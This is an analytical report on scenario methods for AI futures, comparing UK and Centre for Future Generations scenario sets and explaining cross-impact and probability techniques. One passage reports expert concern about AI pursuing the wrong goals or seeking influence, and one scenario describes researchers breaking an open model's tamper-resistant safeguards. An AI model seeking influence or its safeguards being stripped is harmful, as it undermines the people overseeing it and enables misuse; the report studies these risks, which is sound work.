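| Higher use | Controlled access, more safety, higher cooperation | Open access, higher capability, more safety, higher cooperation |

The judgments that matter most for the wish list are the same in both exercises. Both link higher capability to controlled access and less safety, and open access to less safety. Two other judgments reversed. GO-Science matched higher use with controlled access in 2023 and with wider access in 2026, though it adds that adoption could also be very high in a concentrated market.

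The reversal on lower capability is stranger, because the explanation hardly changed. In both versions, the explanation is that many dangers come from rising capability, but misuse could still grow when capability is low, especially if there are many different systems to regulate. In 2023 this was the reason given for linking lower capability with less safety, but in 2026 it accompanies the opposite judgment. Either one of the entries contains a mistake or the considerations are so evenly balanced that they can support both answers. In a strict screening, changing one cell in this way would rule out a different set of futures.

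The 2026 judgments come with more reservations. Open-weight models are harder to monitor, and users can remove their safeguards, but outsiders can test them more thoroughly and study how they work inside. Rivalry between countries may grow as AI becomes more capable, or fear of powerful systems may push them to cooperate. GO-Science also lists combinations that its five scenarios neglect, such as high capability with low adoption, which could happen if access is tightly restricted or if laws and habits limit use.

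### Augmented Growth

Augmented Growth comes closest of the scenarios in the two UK exercises to combining good features. It has the highest scores in the set for security and cooperation, and middling scores for capability and distribution.

Augmented Growth has a middling capability score, but it still meets the four-goal example's definition of rapid growth, which is a large yearly expansion in what the best models can do. In this scenario, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks by 2030, and in some fields completes work that would take an experienced person a month or longer. GO-Science describes this as the continuation of rapid progress. The scenario also does well on cheap abundance, because the economy booms, most workers' real wages rise and AI improves public services such as healthcare. Productivity also rises steeply in Take-Off, but most of the gains there go to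 people who own assets.

Decentralised control is the weak point. Several American companies build the leading systems, and the US government has considerable influence over them. Open-weight models have closed part of the gap, so many people can run and alter capable systems, but few can build one near the frontier. This is close to the "shared" middle state for control suggested earlier, except that the builders are all in one country. GO-Science's descriptor makes the trade-off harder to see because it combines three things in one score: how many companies and countries compete at the frontier, how good open models are and how affordable AI is. Transformation Economy scores 1 on distribution because two companies dominate, and that score doesn't show that most uses of AI there are cheap.

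The combination holds together because dangerous real-world incidents lead developers to make AI safer and allied countries to agree on shared safety standards. Limits on computing power, along with law and custom, keep people involved in most tasks, which gives the labour market time to adapt. The good features depend partly on scarce computing power and on the earlier incidents. Augmented Growth without those incidents would require another reason for governments to cooperate.

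Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy both have a capability score of 3, and their technical descriptions are nearly identical. Transformation Economy has the lowest cooperation score but still reaches 4 on security, so in GO-Science's scenarios most of the security comes from technical research rather than from agreements. Cooperation may matter more for getting other countries to use the safer methods, but in Augmented Growth countries comply only partly with the international standards, and compliance remains difficult to verify.

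GO-Science says that none of the scenarios accounts for intervention by the UK government, but in Augmented Growth the countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which include the UK, have set shared safety standards. It's hard to see how the UK could do that without a policy. This suggests that the writers found it difficult to describe a well-supervised future without government action.

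GO-Science thinks the Augmented Growth combination could exist in 2030, but does not claim that it would last. Looking ahead to 2040, it warns that AI may stop complementing workers once the habits and rules that keep people involved wear away, and that dangerous systems could spread if no one can enforce the safety methods worldwide.

### Nine yes-or-no questions

The Centre for Future Generations worked with more descriptors and fewer experts. Between August 2024 and April 2025 its staff compiled 25 parameters, by its own count, although the published tables name 22. They kept nine that each seemed able to change a policy decision and that overlapped as little as possible in cause and effect. They set aside job losses, for example, as mostly a consequence of how capable AI becomes, and a worldwide economic crisis as mostly a cause of slower progress. Each of the nine is a question with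 a yes or no answer:

- **Useful agents:** can AI agents reliably carry out common office tasks of more than five steps?
- **Automated research:** can AI make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster?
- **Guardrails:** do safeguards in closed models and biological design tools prevent large-scale misuse?
- **Scalable alignment:** does anyone know how to make AI share its developer's goals even when people can no longer check its work?
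- **Narrow US lead:** is the top American developer less than a year ahead of the top Chinese one?
- **Clear front-runner:** is one developer at least a year ahead of all others?
- **Powerful open-weight models:** can the public download a model whose training took more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations?
- **Arms race:** have the American and Chinese governments both launched huge projects to win a decisive advantage through AI?
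- **Multilateral agreement:** have at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, agreed to binding limits on the most powerful models?

Nine such questions have 2⁹ = 512 possible sets of answers. The Centre's team looked for pairs and triples of answers to eliminate, and discarded combinations that were inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant. It then sorted the rest into about ten typical futures, which it developed and merged with the help of some 20 outside experts. Rating every pair and triple of answers is more work than reading all 512 combinations. The team used rules of thumb instead, and published four exclusions with its reasons. Applied separately to all 512 combinations, the exclusions remove the following numbers.

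| Exclusion | Reason | Combinations removed |
|---|---|---|
| No automated research, and no scalable alignment | Alignment is less critical when AI is less capable | 128 |
| A clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, without a multilateral agreement | The two leads cannot both hold | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Misuse matters more for policy, and the team wanted fewer scenarios | 128 |
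| An arms race without automated research | Governments would be unlikely to escalate | 128 |

Some combinations break more than one rule. Together the four leave 210 of the 512.

Only the rules on the front-runner and the arms race exclude combinations because their states cannot, or probably would not, occur together. Those two rules alone leave 336 combinations. The other rules remove a further 126 because the team considered them less relevant. Ritchey's three kinds of incompatibility don't cover low relevance, which needs its own label because a future that is irrelevant to one reader can be exactly what another hopes for.

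The case most relevant to composite futures is one in which open-weight models become as capable as closed ones, which the Centre calls plausible. The Centre says it left out any future without large-scale misuse "not because it is unlikely" but because scenarios with misuse are more useful for anticipating policy problems. The absence of a benign open future from its scenarios is therefore not a finding about whether one could occur.

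The rules also tilt the set towards fast progress. Half of the original 512 combinations include automated research, but 168 of the 210 that remain (80%) do, because two of the four rules remove only combinations without it. The number of remaining combinations is therefore weak evidence of how likely or robust fast futures are.

### Where three goals survive

The Centre's nearest equivalents to rapid growth, strong oversight and decentralised control are automated research, a multilateral agreement and powerful open-weight models. The four rules allow futures with all three. Of the 336 combinations that pass the two incompatibility rules, 64 contain all three, and 32 of those remain after all four rules are applied. But if the open-weight rule works as the Centre's explanation describes, guardrails fail in all 32. In that case, the three goals occur together only with large-scale misuse,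 which results from an editorial decision.

None of the rules directly addresses combining an agreement that limits powerful models with models that anyone can download, which is the sharpest form of the conflict between oversight and control. The two can coexist on paper, since an agreement might come after a powerful model is already public. But the survival of these 64 combinations shows that the published rules don't address the conflict, not that oversight and openness are compatible. Affordable goods are missing here too, since no parameter concerns prices or how people share the benefits.

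The final scenarios by Özcan and colleagues show how these choices affect a story. In The Plateau, progress slows because developers run out of good training data and investors lose interest. One ending, A Bright Winter, comes close to combining the good features, but it lacks fast progress. Companies release smaller and older models, local groups adapt them to their own languages and needs, open-source alternatives keep prices low, and large organisations adopt better defences against cybercrime. By 2029, AI is widely accessible and part of everyday life.

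In the other ending, Decentralised Mayhem, a fictional company called OmniAI publishes a powerful model with safeguards meant to resist tampering. The safeguards hold until December 2027, when a research group breaks them without harming the model's performance. Criminals use the altered versions for automated hacking. The US, the EU and China ban the publication of models above a certain size, but the bans come too late to stop the copies already in circulation.

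Together, the two endings suggest that open AI is pleasant while it is weak and disastrous once it is strong. The mechanism in the second ending is believable, but the Centre used relevance as its reason for leaving out the scenario in which a strong open model appears and defenders cope. The endings therefore don't show how often a strong open model would lead to disaster.

### Values and definitions that do not match

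The Centre printed the exact parameter values for each rule, but those for open-weight models do not match its explanation. According to the explanation, the team excluded futures with powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, which means open-weight models = 1 and guardrails = 1. The printed values are open-weight models = 1 and guardrails = 0, which would remove the futures with misuse that the team wanted to keep. Both versions leave 210 combinations, so the total does not reveal the error. However, 70 of the 210 combinations left by the printed version have open models and working guardrails, and the version in the explanation would exclude all of these.

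Even the corrected rule does not quite express what the team meant. The guardrails question concerns closed models and biological design tools, so a future can have perfect safeguards on every closed model while criminals misuse an open one. The rule needs a parameter that records whether anyone misuses open-weight models, but strictly speaking, none of the nine does.

The alignment rule has a milder problem. The stated reason for it is that alignment matters less in futures without automated research, which would justify ignoring the alignment question there. But the printed rule removes only the futures where the answer is no, so every remaining future without automated research has solved the alignment of systems that people can no longer check. That is an odd assumption for The Plateau, where AI agents still lose track during long tasks. If the team used "yes" only as a placeholder, the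 assumption is harmless, but anyone reusing the list should know that the "yes" is a placeholder.

The front-runner rule depends on a larger assumption about what counts as a narrow US lead. The Centre's table of parameters defines it as the top American developer being less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, but the explanation of the rule defines it as the US being at least a year ahead. Under the second definition the rule makes no sense, because an American company a year ahead of everyone would meet both conditions, and the rule would exclude one of the most obvious futures.

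With the definition in the table, the rule works if the front-runner is American, because a company that is a year ahead of everyone cannot also be less than a year ahead of its Chinese competitor. But if the front-runner is Chinese, the top American developer is behind, and so less than a year ahead, and both conditions hold. The same can happen if the leader is a European company or a group of countries that build AI together. The multilateral exemption covers some of these joint projects. Without it, the rule works only if no one outside the US can take a clear lead.

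The Centre justifies the rule by noting that companies currently lead AI development. That is a reason to doubt that a multilateral project will take the lead, but it has no bearing on where the leading company is based. GO-Science treats a Chinese lead as a real possibility and says that slow progress in the US would make it more likely. The rule removes 64 combinations, and a team that expected China to take the lead would want to keep some of them. The rule would be unnecessary if the question of who leads had more possible answers, such as "American", "Chinese", "other" and "nobody".

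The UK scenarios also cast some doubt on the arms race rule. The Centre calls an arms race without automated research unrealistic, because governments would be unlikely to make AI a national security priority without the explosive progress that automated research could bring. In GO-Science's Open Frontier, the world has split into American and Chinese spheres of influence and government cyberattacks are raising tensions, even though AI capability has the lowest possible score. The match isn't exact, since Open Frontier does not mention the large national projects in the Centre's definition, and its AI does speed up research to some degree. Still, it shows that another group of experts found something similar plausible. Either the rule is too strict or Open Frontier is less coherent than it seems.

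### Likelihood, pace and overlapping experts

In *Examining the Differential Risk from High-level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (2022), Kilian, Ventura and Bailey asked specialists in the public and private sectors to classify possible developments in AI by impact and likelihood. They offered the resulting framework as a template for studying alternative futures. Survey respondents were more uncertain about a future with one powerful AI agent, confident that many agents would interact, and increasingly concerned about AI that pursues the wrong goals or seeks influence.

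Asking experts how likely each development is complements a consistency check but can't replace it. Experts may think that widespread agents and strong oversight are each likely but doubt that the two would occur in the same future, and asking about them separately doesn't reveal that doubt. Neither GO-Science nor the Centre estimated how likely its scenarios were, so readers learn which combinations the raters could imagine but not how likely those combinations are.

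The most recent official scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) vary only in the pace of AI progress, so they contain no pairs of descriptors to compare. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) presents four possible paths. According to a summary on the OECD's page *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, these range from stalled to accelerated development and draw on expert opinion and the organisation's trial indicators of AI capability. Nothing in the OECD's descriptions suggests that its team screened combinations. The scenarios could supply finer states for the pace descriptor, which the UK and the Centre divided into only two when they screened, but they don't show whether fast progress leaves room for oversight or for wide access.

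Agreement among these exercises is weaker evidence than the number of organisations suggests, because many of the same people took part. Hamish Hobbs and Dexter Docherty, who wrote the OECD paper with four colleagues, both contributed to the Centre's scenarios. Docherty also advised GO-Science on its 2023 set and Hobbs on its 2026 set. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, advised both the Centre and GO-Science's update, and several experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Anton Korinek, helped with both UK exercises. The Centre also took the UK's use of morphological analysis as support for its own choice of method. The groups' shared belief that open models mean less safety may be well founded, but their agreement is not independent confirmation of it.

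## Probability judgments and cross-impact analysis

Scenario sets without probabilities, such as those of GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations, don't distinguish a future that needs one lucky accident from a future that needs five. Probabilities do, and unlike a rating of 2 in a consistency matrix, they can be checked against events later. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 domain experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) about AI, pandemics and other dangers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the first answers with what happened.

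### What separate probabilities allow

Suppose, for illustration, that a panel gives these probabilities for 2035: 0.6 for rapid progress, 0.5 for strong oversight, 0.4 for decentralised control and 0.5 for cheap AI goods.

The composite requires all four goals, so its probability is at most that of the least likely goal, 0.4. The lower limit is 0 because the probabilities of missing each goal add up to 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 2, and when that total is at least 1, the misses can cover every possible future. If the goals were independent, the composite's probability would be 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06.

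For n goals with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the limits are

max(0, p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

Unless every goal is very likely, the goals' separate probabilities don't guarantee any chance of achieving them all together. If four goals are equally likely, each must have a probability above 75% to guarantee some chance of a composite that achieves all four. At 90% each, the composite has at least a 60% chance, however the goals affect one another.

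Similar limits apply to conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing if another holds. Picture 100 equally likely futures, with rapid progress in 60 and strong oversight in 50. The two must overlap in at least 10 futures and can overlap in at most 50. So P(strong given rapid) lies between 10/60 and 50/60, or 1/6 and 5/6. In general,

(P(A) + P(B) − 1) / P(B) ≤ P(A given B) ≤ P(A) / P(B)

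except that the lower limit is never below 0 and the upper limit never above 1.

Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, works through the same pair of probabilities. Experts contradict themselves if they give rapid progress a probability of 0.6 and strong oversight a probability of 0.5, but think rapid progress would make strong oversight impossible. Either they forgot about rapid progress when they estimated the probability of strong oversight, or they exaggerated the conflict. Gordon thinks learning which judgment to revise is one of the main benefits of the exercise.

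Probabilities for pairs can also reveal a conflict that yes-or-no verdicts miss. In the earlier example, any two of rapid growth, strong oversight and decentralised control can coexist, but only without the third. If each of the three resulting futures has a probability of 1/3, then each goal has a probability of 2/3 and each pair of goals has a probability of 1/3, so every pair passes a consistency check. The probability that at least one goal occurs equals the sum for the single goals (2), minus the sum for the pairs (1), plus the probability of all three. This total cannot exceed 1, so the probability of all three must be zero.

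The pair probabilities settle the matter here because the three futures leave no probability for anything else. Less extreme numbers usually leave a range.

### From a card game to a computer program

Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised cross-impact analysis in 1966 to forecast events that affect one another. They first used it in a game called Future, which the Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical Company gave away. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to determine whether the event occurred. If it did, the back of the card showed how the probabilities of other events changed. Players could also invest in an event to make it more likely, and sometimes the best investment was in a different event that would raise the probability of the one they wanted.

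In 1968 Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program. Their rule for changing a probability P to a new value P′ was

P′ = P + s × P × (1 − P)

where s runs from −1 for a strongly inhibiting event to 1 for a strongly promoting one, and shrinks if the first event happens late in the period. The formula keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but it also limits how much one event can do. An event with a probability of 0.2 can rise to 0.36 at most, even if the other event makes it almost certain. In that version an event that failed to occur also had no effect on the rest.

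The later version that Gordon describes uses odds, meaning the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Experts estimate the probability of each event, and then its probability if each of the others occurs. Dividing the new odds by the initial odds gives an odds ratio for every ordered pair. A standard formula gives the ratios for events that fail to occur. The computer then follows these steps:

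1. Pick an event at random.
2. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. The event occurs if the number is below its current probability.
3. Multiply the odds of the undecided events by the matching odds ratios.
4. Repeat until every event has an outcome, which completes one run.
5. Do many runs and count how often each event occurs.

An illustrative matrix for three of the goals shows how the steps work. Each row gives the probabilities of the other goals if the goal on the left is met. In every pair, meeting one goal slightly lowers the probability of the other.

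| | Rapid | Strong | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial probability | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| If rapid | | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| If strong | 0.54 | | 0.30 |
| If decentralised | 0.525 | 0.375 | |

Suppose the computer picks oversight first and draws 0.31, so oversight is strong. The probability of rapid progress falls to 0.54 and that of decentralised control to 0.30. The computer picks pace next and draws 0.22, so progress is rapid. This multiplies the odds of decentralised control by 0.81, lowering its probability to 0.26. The last draw is 0.71, so control is concentrated and the run does not produce the composite.

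Over many runs, all three goals occur together about 7% of the time, compared with 12% if they were independent. If cheap goods had a 50% chance regardless of the other outcomes, the full composite would occur in about 3.5% of runs.

The 7% is less precise than it looks, because the nine numbers in the table are compatible with any probability from 0 to 0.13 for the three goals together. It comes from step 3, which assumes that oversight has the same effect on control whether progress is rapid or gradual. In the three-way conflict, that effect differs, because inspectors can keep up with many developers only if progress is gradual. A panel that believed in that conflict could fill in exactly these numbers, and the program would still give the impossible combination a 7% chance. Gordon acknowledges that effects among three or more events may matter, but including them would greatly increase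 the number of judgments to collect.

The matrix is more useful for comparisons. In Gordon's sample study of the chemical industry, setting the probability of greater government intervention to 100% raises the chance of declining returns on conventional research from 20% to 29%. Someone who wants the composite could add an event such as "reliable remote inspection of AI models", set its probability to 100% and see how much more likely the composite becomes. The size of the change still depends on the same assumption about pairs.

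Classic cross-impact analysis also concerns events that occur *by* some date. Strong oversight and decentralised control could both occur by 2035 without ever coexisting, for example if governments created strong inspectorates only after banning open models. To test a composite, the panel has to ask what will be true *in* a given year.

### Judgments that contradict one another

The limits above apply to each conditional probability separately, but a stricter rule connects P(A given B) with P(B given A). The probability that A and B both occur equals both P(A) × P(B given A) and P(B) × P(A given B), so the two products must match.

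Gordon's own chemical industry matrix fails this test. Its five events form ten pairs, and the products match in only two. The worst mismatch involves research by computer (initial probability 0.25) and declining returns on conventional research (0.20). If computers take over much of the research, the probability of declining returns falls to 0.05, which gives a joint probability of 0.0125. If returns decline, the probability of computer research rises to 0.50, which gives a joint probability of 0.10, eight times as high.

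Both entries make sense as statements about causes. Falling returns would push companies towards computers, and computers might then relieve the pressure on conventional research. But the entries cannot both be right as probabilities, because if A makes B less likely, B must make A less likely too. The same problem can arise when people rate AI goals. Rapid progress might frighten governments into strong oversight, while strong oversight might slow progress. Cross-impact balances can record both influences without contradiction because they don't use probabilities.

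Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021), in *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, warn that judgments collected without guidance may not fit any probability distribution, and that it can be hard to tell which of them is wrong. They therefore help experts keep each new statement compatible with the earlier ones. They treat the statements as constraints, which may be ranges instead of exact numbers, and compute the lowest and highest risk that the constraints allow. They had safety-critical systems such as nuclear waste repositories in mind, where underestimating a risk is the worse mistake, so the upper limit matters most. For a composite future that someone is counting on, the cautious figure is the lower limit on its probability, which is zero in the example above.

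Roponen and Salo (2023), in *A probabilistic cross-impact methodology for explorative scenario analysis*, accept contradictory judgments and look for the closest coherent set. They ask experts by what factor the probability of A changes once B is known to occur. This multiplier is the same in both directions. In the matrix above, for example, it is 0.9 for rapid progress and strong oversight, whichever is known to occur. Asking for multipliers halves the number of questions and prevents the kind of mismatch in Gordon's matrix.

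Other contradictions remain. In Roponen and Salo's invented example of an island planning its electricity supply, the multipliers look reasonable, but the joint probabilities for nuclear power and renewable energy add up to 1.014 instead of 1. Their program keeps the experts' probabilities for single outcomes and chooses the distribution that minimizes the total squared difference between its pair probabilities and the experts'. It can then identify the judgments that had to change most, so that the experts can reconsider them.

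The closest distribution is often not unique, because there are far more combinations than pairs. Roponen and Salo's program tends to pick one that spreads probability evenly, but they also show how to find the highest probability that any equally close distribution gives a chosen scenario. Reversing the search gives the lowest. For a composite, this range is more informative than a single best fit. *Refining a probabilistic cross-impact methodology for scenario analysis*, a student project at Aalto University, tried a different definition of the multiplier. The most probable scenarios kept similar probabilities, but those of the other scenarios, which are likely to include a wish list with several demanding goals, changed significantly.

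All these versions need many judgments. Ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and forty require 1,560, at which point Gordon expects people to lose attention. *Cross-Impact Analysis with Crowdsourcing for Constructing Consistent Scenarios* (2026) lists reliance on a few experts and inconsistent judgments among the standing criticisms, and gathers opinions from a larger group instead. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) uses an AI model to simulate the experts, who agree on the descriptors, states and interactions. Both approaches save experts' time, but a larger or simulated panel can still agree on judgments about pairs that don't determine the composite's probability.

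### Why a detailed future seems likely

Someone could ask people how likely the whole composite is instead of building a matrix, but people often judge a combination to be more likely than one of its parts, which can't be true.

In the best-known demonstration, from *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement, 85% chose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Expertise in the subject didn't help much. On five medical problems, an average of 91% of doctors' answers judged an unlikely symptom less probable than the same symptom combined with a typical one. Training in statistics helped more, but in one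 group of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% still made the mistake in a version of the Linda problem.

Tversky and Kahneman also tested forecasts. One group estimated the probability that an event would occur in 1983, and another estimated the probability that both that event and a possible cause would occur.

| Event alone | Estimate | Event with a cause | Estimate |
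|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

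The estimates are geometric means. Students answered the flood question. The people who judged the diplomatic crisis were attending a forecasting congress in Istanbul, and most were professional analysts. They gave the longer scenario more than three times the probability of the shorter one.

No individual forecaster contradicted themselves, because nobody saw both versions. The mention of Poland may have given the second group a useful idea that the first group had overlooked, and a higher estimate would then be reasonable. But the first group's question already covered every route to a suspension, including that one. So even on this reading, people underestimate an outcome stated on its own because they don't think of the ways it could come about. This explanation doesn't fit the Linda experiment, since the students compared the two statements directly.

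Tversky and Kahneman attribute the error to people judging something other than probability. With Linda, they judge how well a description fits her. With a cause and an effect, they tend to judge how likely the effect would be *if* the cause occurred, and that higher number raises their estimate of both happening together. When asked about a man's heart attacks and his age, 58% of respondents thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question paired one man's heart attacks with a different man's age, the figure fell to 29%.

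Writers of composite futures are prone to this mistake because they have to explain how the features fit together. The resignations in GO-Science's Unpredictable Advanced AI make the story more convincing but less probable, since open-source developers could also reach the frontier first without them. A plan with five steps, each 80% likely once the earlier ones have succeeded, has only a 33% chance overall.

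Errors are much rarer when the parts of a description visibly clash. Few people in the experiments made the error when judging a man who is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby. So people may well notice a conflict in a bare list of AI goals but overlook it once a writer supplies a plausible link. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using a scenario's plausibility as a measure of its probability.

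### Forecasts about AI

The Metaculus questions about AI Pathways are a natural place to look for probabilities that link features of its two futures, Tool AI and d/acc. The Foresight Institute offered $5,000 for the eight best commenters on these questions, judged on insight rather than forecast accuracy. According to Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways*, the competition ended in November 2025, and the questions remain open for forecasts until 2030.

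Foresight's descriptions include no question that combines milestones from both futures. Separate questions can show whether each future is on course, but they seldom show whether the best features of both could occur together. As a hypothetical example, suppose forecasters gave a Tool AI milestone a 30% chance and a d/acc milestone a 20% chance. The chance of both occurring could be anywhere from 0 to 20%. If the Tool AI milestone occurred, the chance of the d/acc milestone could be anywhere from 0 to two thirds, so the forecasts would not show whether one makes the other more or less likely.

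Metaculus has also run AI Pathways, a project with the Future of Life Institute to help American policymakers deal with the risks of advanced AI. Aldred, who wrote the report on its first workshop, credits both subject experts and professional forecasters. The existential risk tournament also covered a range of separate threats. There seems to be no published joint forecast for pace, oversight, control and prices, so the limits set by the individual probabilities are the best available answer.

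Asking forecasters for the chance that all four goals hold in 2035 would narrow those limits a great deal. The four separate questions could appear beside this one, so that forecasters notice if they rate the combination as more likely than one of the goals. The joint question can also be scored whether progress is rapid or gradual, whereas a conditional question such as "if progress is rapid, will oversight be strong?" can't be scored if progress turns out to be gradual.

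A complete set of probabilities for the four goals takes fifteen questions: four about single goals, six about pairs, four about triples and one about all four. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that an AI system took five minutes and cost $8 to forecast a question that won't resolve until 2040. Its forecast was 7%, compared with 8.8% from a rival AI system and 5% to 10% from a human superforecaster. At that price, all fifteen answers would cost $120.

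Close agreement on one question doesn't show that any of the three forecasters is right, let alone that one forecaster's fifteen answers would be consistent. Consistency is quick to check, though. The fifteen answers determine a probability for each of the sixteen combinations, and if any of these is negative, the answers contradict each other.

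## Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, published the cross-impact balances method in 2006. It avoids contradictions like those in Gordon's chemical industry matrix by leaving out probabilities. Experts judge only how far each state of one descriptor promotes or hinders each state of another.

Researchers have mostly used the method for energy, climate and sustainability, according to *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, a page by ZIRIUS, the Stuttgart centre that maintains the method's software. One ZIRIUS project in the Northern Black Forest looked for policies that would improve cooperation between towns, use less land and strengthen the regional economy at the same time. Testing a composite future is the same kind of problem. A consistency matrix can show that the parts don't exclude one another, but cross-impact balances are designed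 to detect whether they may still displace one another over time.

### Adding up the influences

Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes the procedure:

1. For each pair of descriptors, in both directions, experts score the influence of every state of one on every state of the other. The usual scale runs from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).
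2. The analyst picks a combination. For each descriptor, the analyst adds up the influences that the chosen states of the other descriptors have on each of its possible states.
3. A descriptor passes if none of its other states has a higher total than the chosen one. Ties pass.
4. The combination passes if every descriptor does.

Let Cᵢⱼ(k, l) be the influence of state k of descriptor i on state l of descriptor j, and let zᵢ be the state chosen for descriptor i. The combination passes if

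Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every descriptor j and every state l of that descriptor

Weimer-Jehle calls such a combination consistent. Since the word has a weaker meaning in a consistency matrix, "stable" is a clearer name here.

Weimer-Jehle recommends that the scores for one state's influence on all the states of another descriptor sum to zero, though the procedure works without this rule. Under the rule, if strong oversight hinders rapid progress by 1, it has to promote gradual progress by 1. Adding the same number to every score in such a group doesn't change which combinations are stable, because it affects all the alternatives equally. Multiplying every influence on one descriptor by the same positive number doesn't either, so a specialist in oversight could use a scale up to 10 while a specialist in prices used a scale up to 3.

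Experts score only direct influences, and summing the scores accounts for the indirect ones. Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, so there are 243 combinations. Only two are stable. Either everyone is indifferent, or Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray have the same opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly, because Ray influences Helen and Helen influences Tom.

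### The four goals as influences

The table gives illustrative scores for the four goals. Each number is the influence of the row's state on the column's state.

| | Rapid | Strong | Decentralised | Cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Strong | −1 | | −1 | 0 |
| Decentralised | −1 | −1 | | +1 |
| Cheap | +1 | 0 | 0 | |
| **Total for the composite** | −1 | −3 | −3 | +3 |

Opposite source states have opposite effects, so gradual progress promotes strong oversight by 2. The scores for the states not shown at the top follow from the zero-sum rule.

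The invented scores reflect familiar arguments. Rapid progress makes it hard for inspectors to keep up and favours the firms with the most computing power, but it also lets AI produce more for less. Inspections take time, and their cost drives out small developers. Having many developers makes inspection harder and slows progress at the frontier by splitting up talent and computing power, but competition among them lowers prices. Cheap goods attract customers, whose spending funds further progress.

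The composite passes only on cheap goods and fails on pace, oversight and control. For oversight, "strong" has a total of −3, so "weak" has +3 and is much better supported.

Two of the sixteen combinations are stable. They are exact opposites, and each meets two of the goals.

| | Pace | Oversight | Control | AI goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast world | Rapid, +3 | Weak, +1 | Concentrated, +1 | Cheap, +1 |
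| Slow world | Gradual, +3 | Strong, +1 | Decentralised, +1 | Costly, +1 |

In the fast world, rapid progress weakens oversight and concentrates control in a few rich firms, and both effects keep progress rapid. In the slow world, inspectors can keep up and small developers can compete, which keeps progress slow. Strong oversight occurs only with costly goods because both are linked to the pace of progress, although neither affects the other directly.

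Three of the combinations with three goals are close to stable, and each would become stable if one score changed by one point. Rapid progress, strong oversight and cheap goods with *concentrated* control fail only on oversight, and would be stable if rapid progress hindered oversight by 1 instead of 2. If only rapid progress is given up, the combination fails only on price, and if only strong oversight is given up, it fails only on control. If only cheap goods are given up, the combination is much further from stable because it fails on all four descriptors.

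### Where the composite goes

An unstable combination can still occur, and Weimer-Jehle uses a procedure called succession to work out what would follow it. The analyst replaces poorly supported states with better supported ones, recalculates the totals and repeats. Since the number of combinations is finite, this always ends in a stable combination or a cycle. A matrix can have cycles and no stable combination.

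The result can depend on which descriptor changes first. Under the "local" rule, it is the one with the largest gap between its chosen state and its best supported state. In the composite, oversight and control tie for the largest gap. If oversight weakens first, control is the only descriptor still failing, and it becomes concentrated next, which turns the composite into the fast world. Changing control first, or both at once, gives the same result.

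The "adiabatic" rule suits systems in which some descriptors react faster than others. The analyst ranks the descriptors by speed, and the fastest one that fails changes first. If that is pace, progress becomes gradual and only price still fails. Goods then become costly, and the composite turns into the slow world. Which two goals survive therefore depends on whether inspectors give way before developers slow down.

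Under the "global" rule, which analysts use most often, all failing descriptors change at once. The composite then becomes gradual, weak, concentrated and cheap. All four descriptors fail again, which returns them to rapid, strong, decentralised and costly, and the two combinations alternate forever. Eight of the sixteen combinations end in this cycle, and four end in each stable world. The cycle arises only if everything reacts at the same speed and overshoots, so it should not be read as a forecast of AI policy swinging back and forth. Weimer-Jehle also describes an "incremental" rule, which lets descriptors move only to a neighbouring state. With two states per descriptor, it is the same as the global rule.

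The choice of rule affects the cycles and the weight of each stable combination (the number of combinations that end there, including itself), but never which combinations are stable.

An analysis can also consider many orders of change instead of choosing one. *Pathways for socio-economic system transitions expressed as a Markov chain* does this for a model of population change with three variables and 27 combinations. A Markov chain gives the probability of each next step from the present state alone. The chain added information about routes, but some ways of building it could lose information about the stable combinations. In the example with four goals, if each of the three failing descriptors were equally likely to change first, the composite would end in the fast world two-thirds of the time and in the slow world one-third.

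### What would have to change

Some people argue that openness helps oversight, because outsiders can examine open-weight models and report their flaws. We can represent this view by raising the influence of decentralised control on strong oversight from −1 to +3. The composite's total for oversight then rises from −3 to +1, so oversight now holds. But rapid progress still concentrates control, which removes the outside scrutiny and weakens oversight. The fast and slow worlds remain the only stable combinations.

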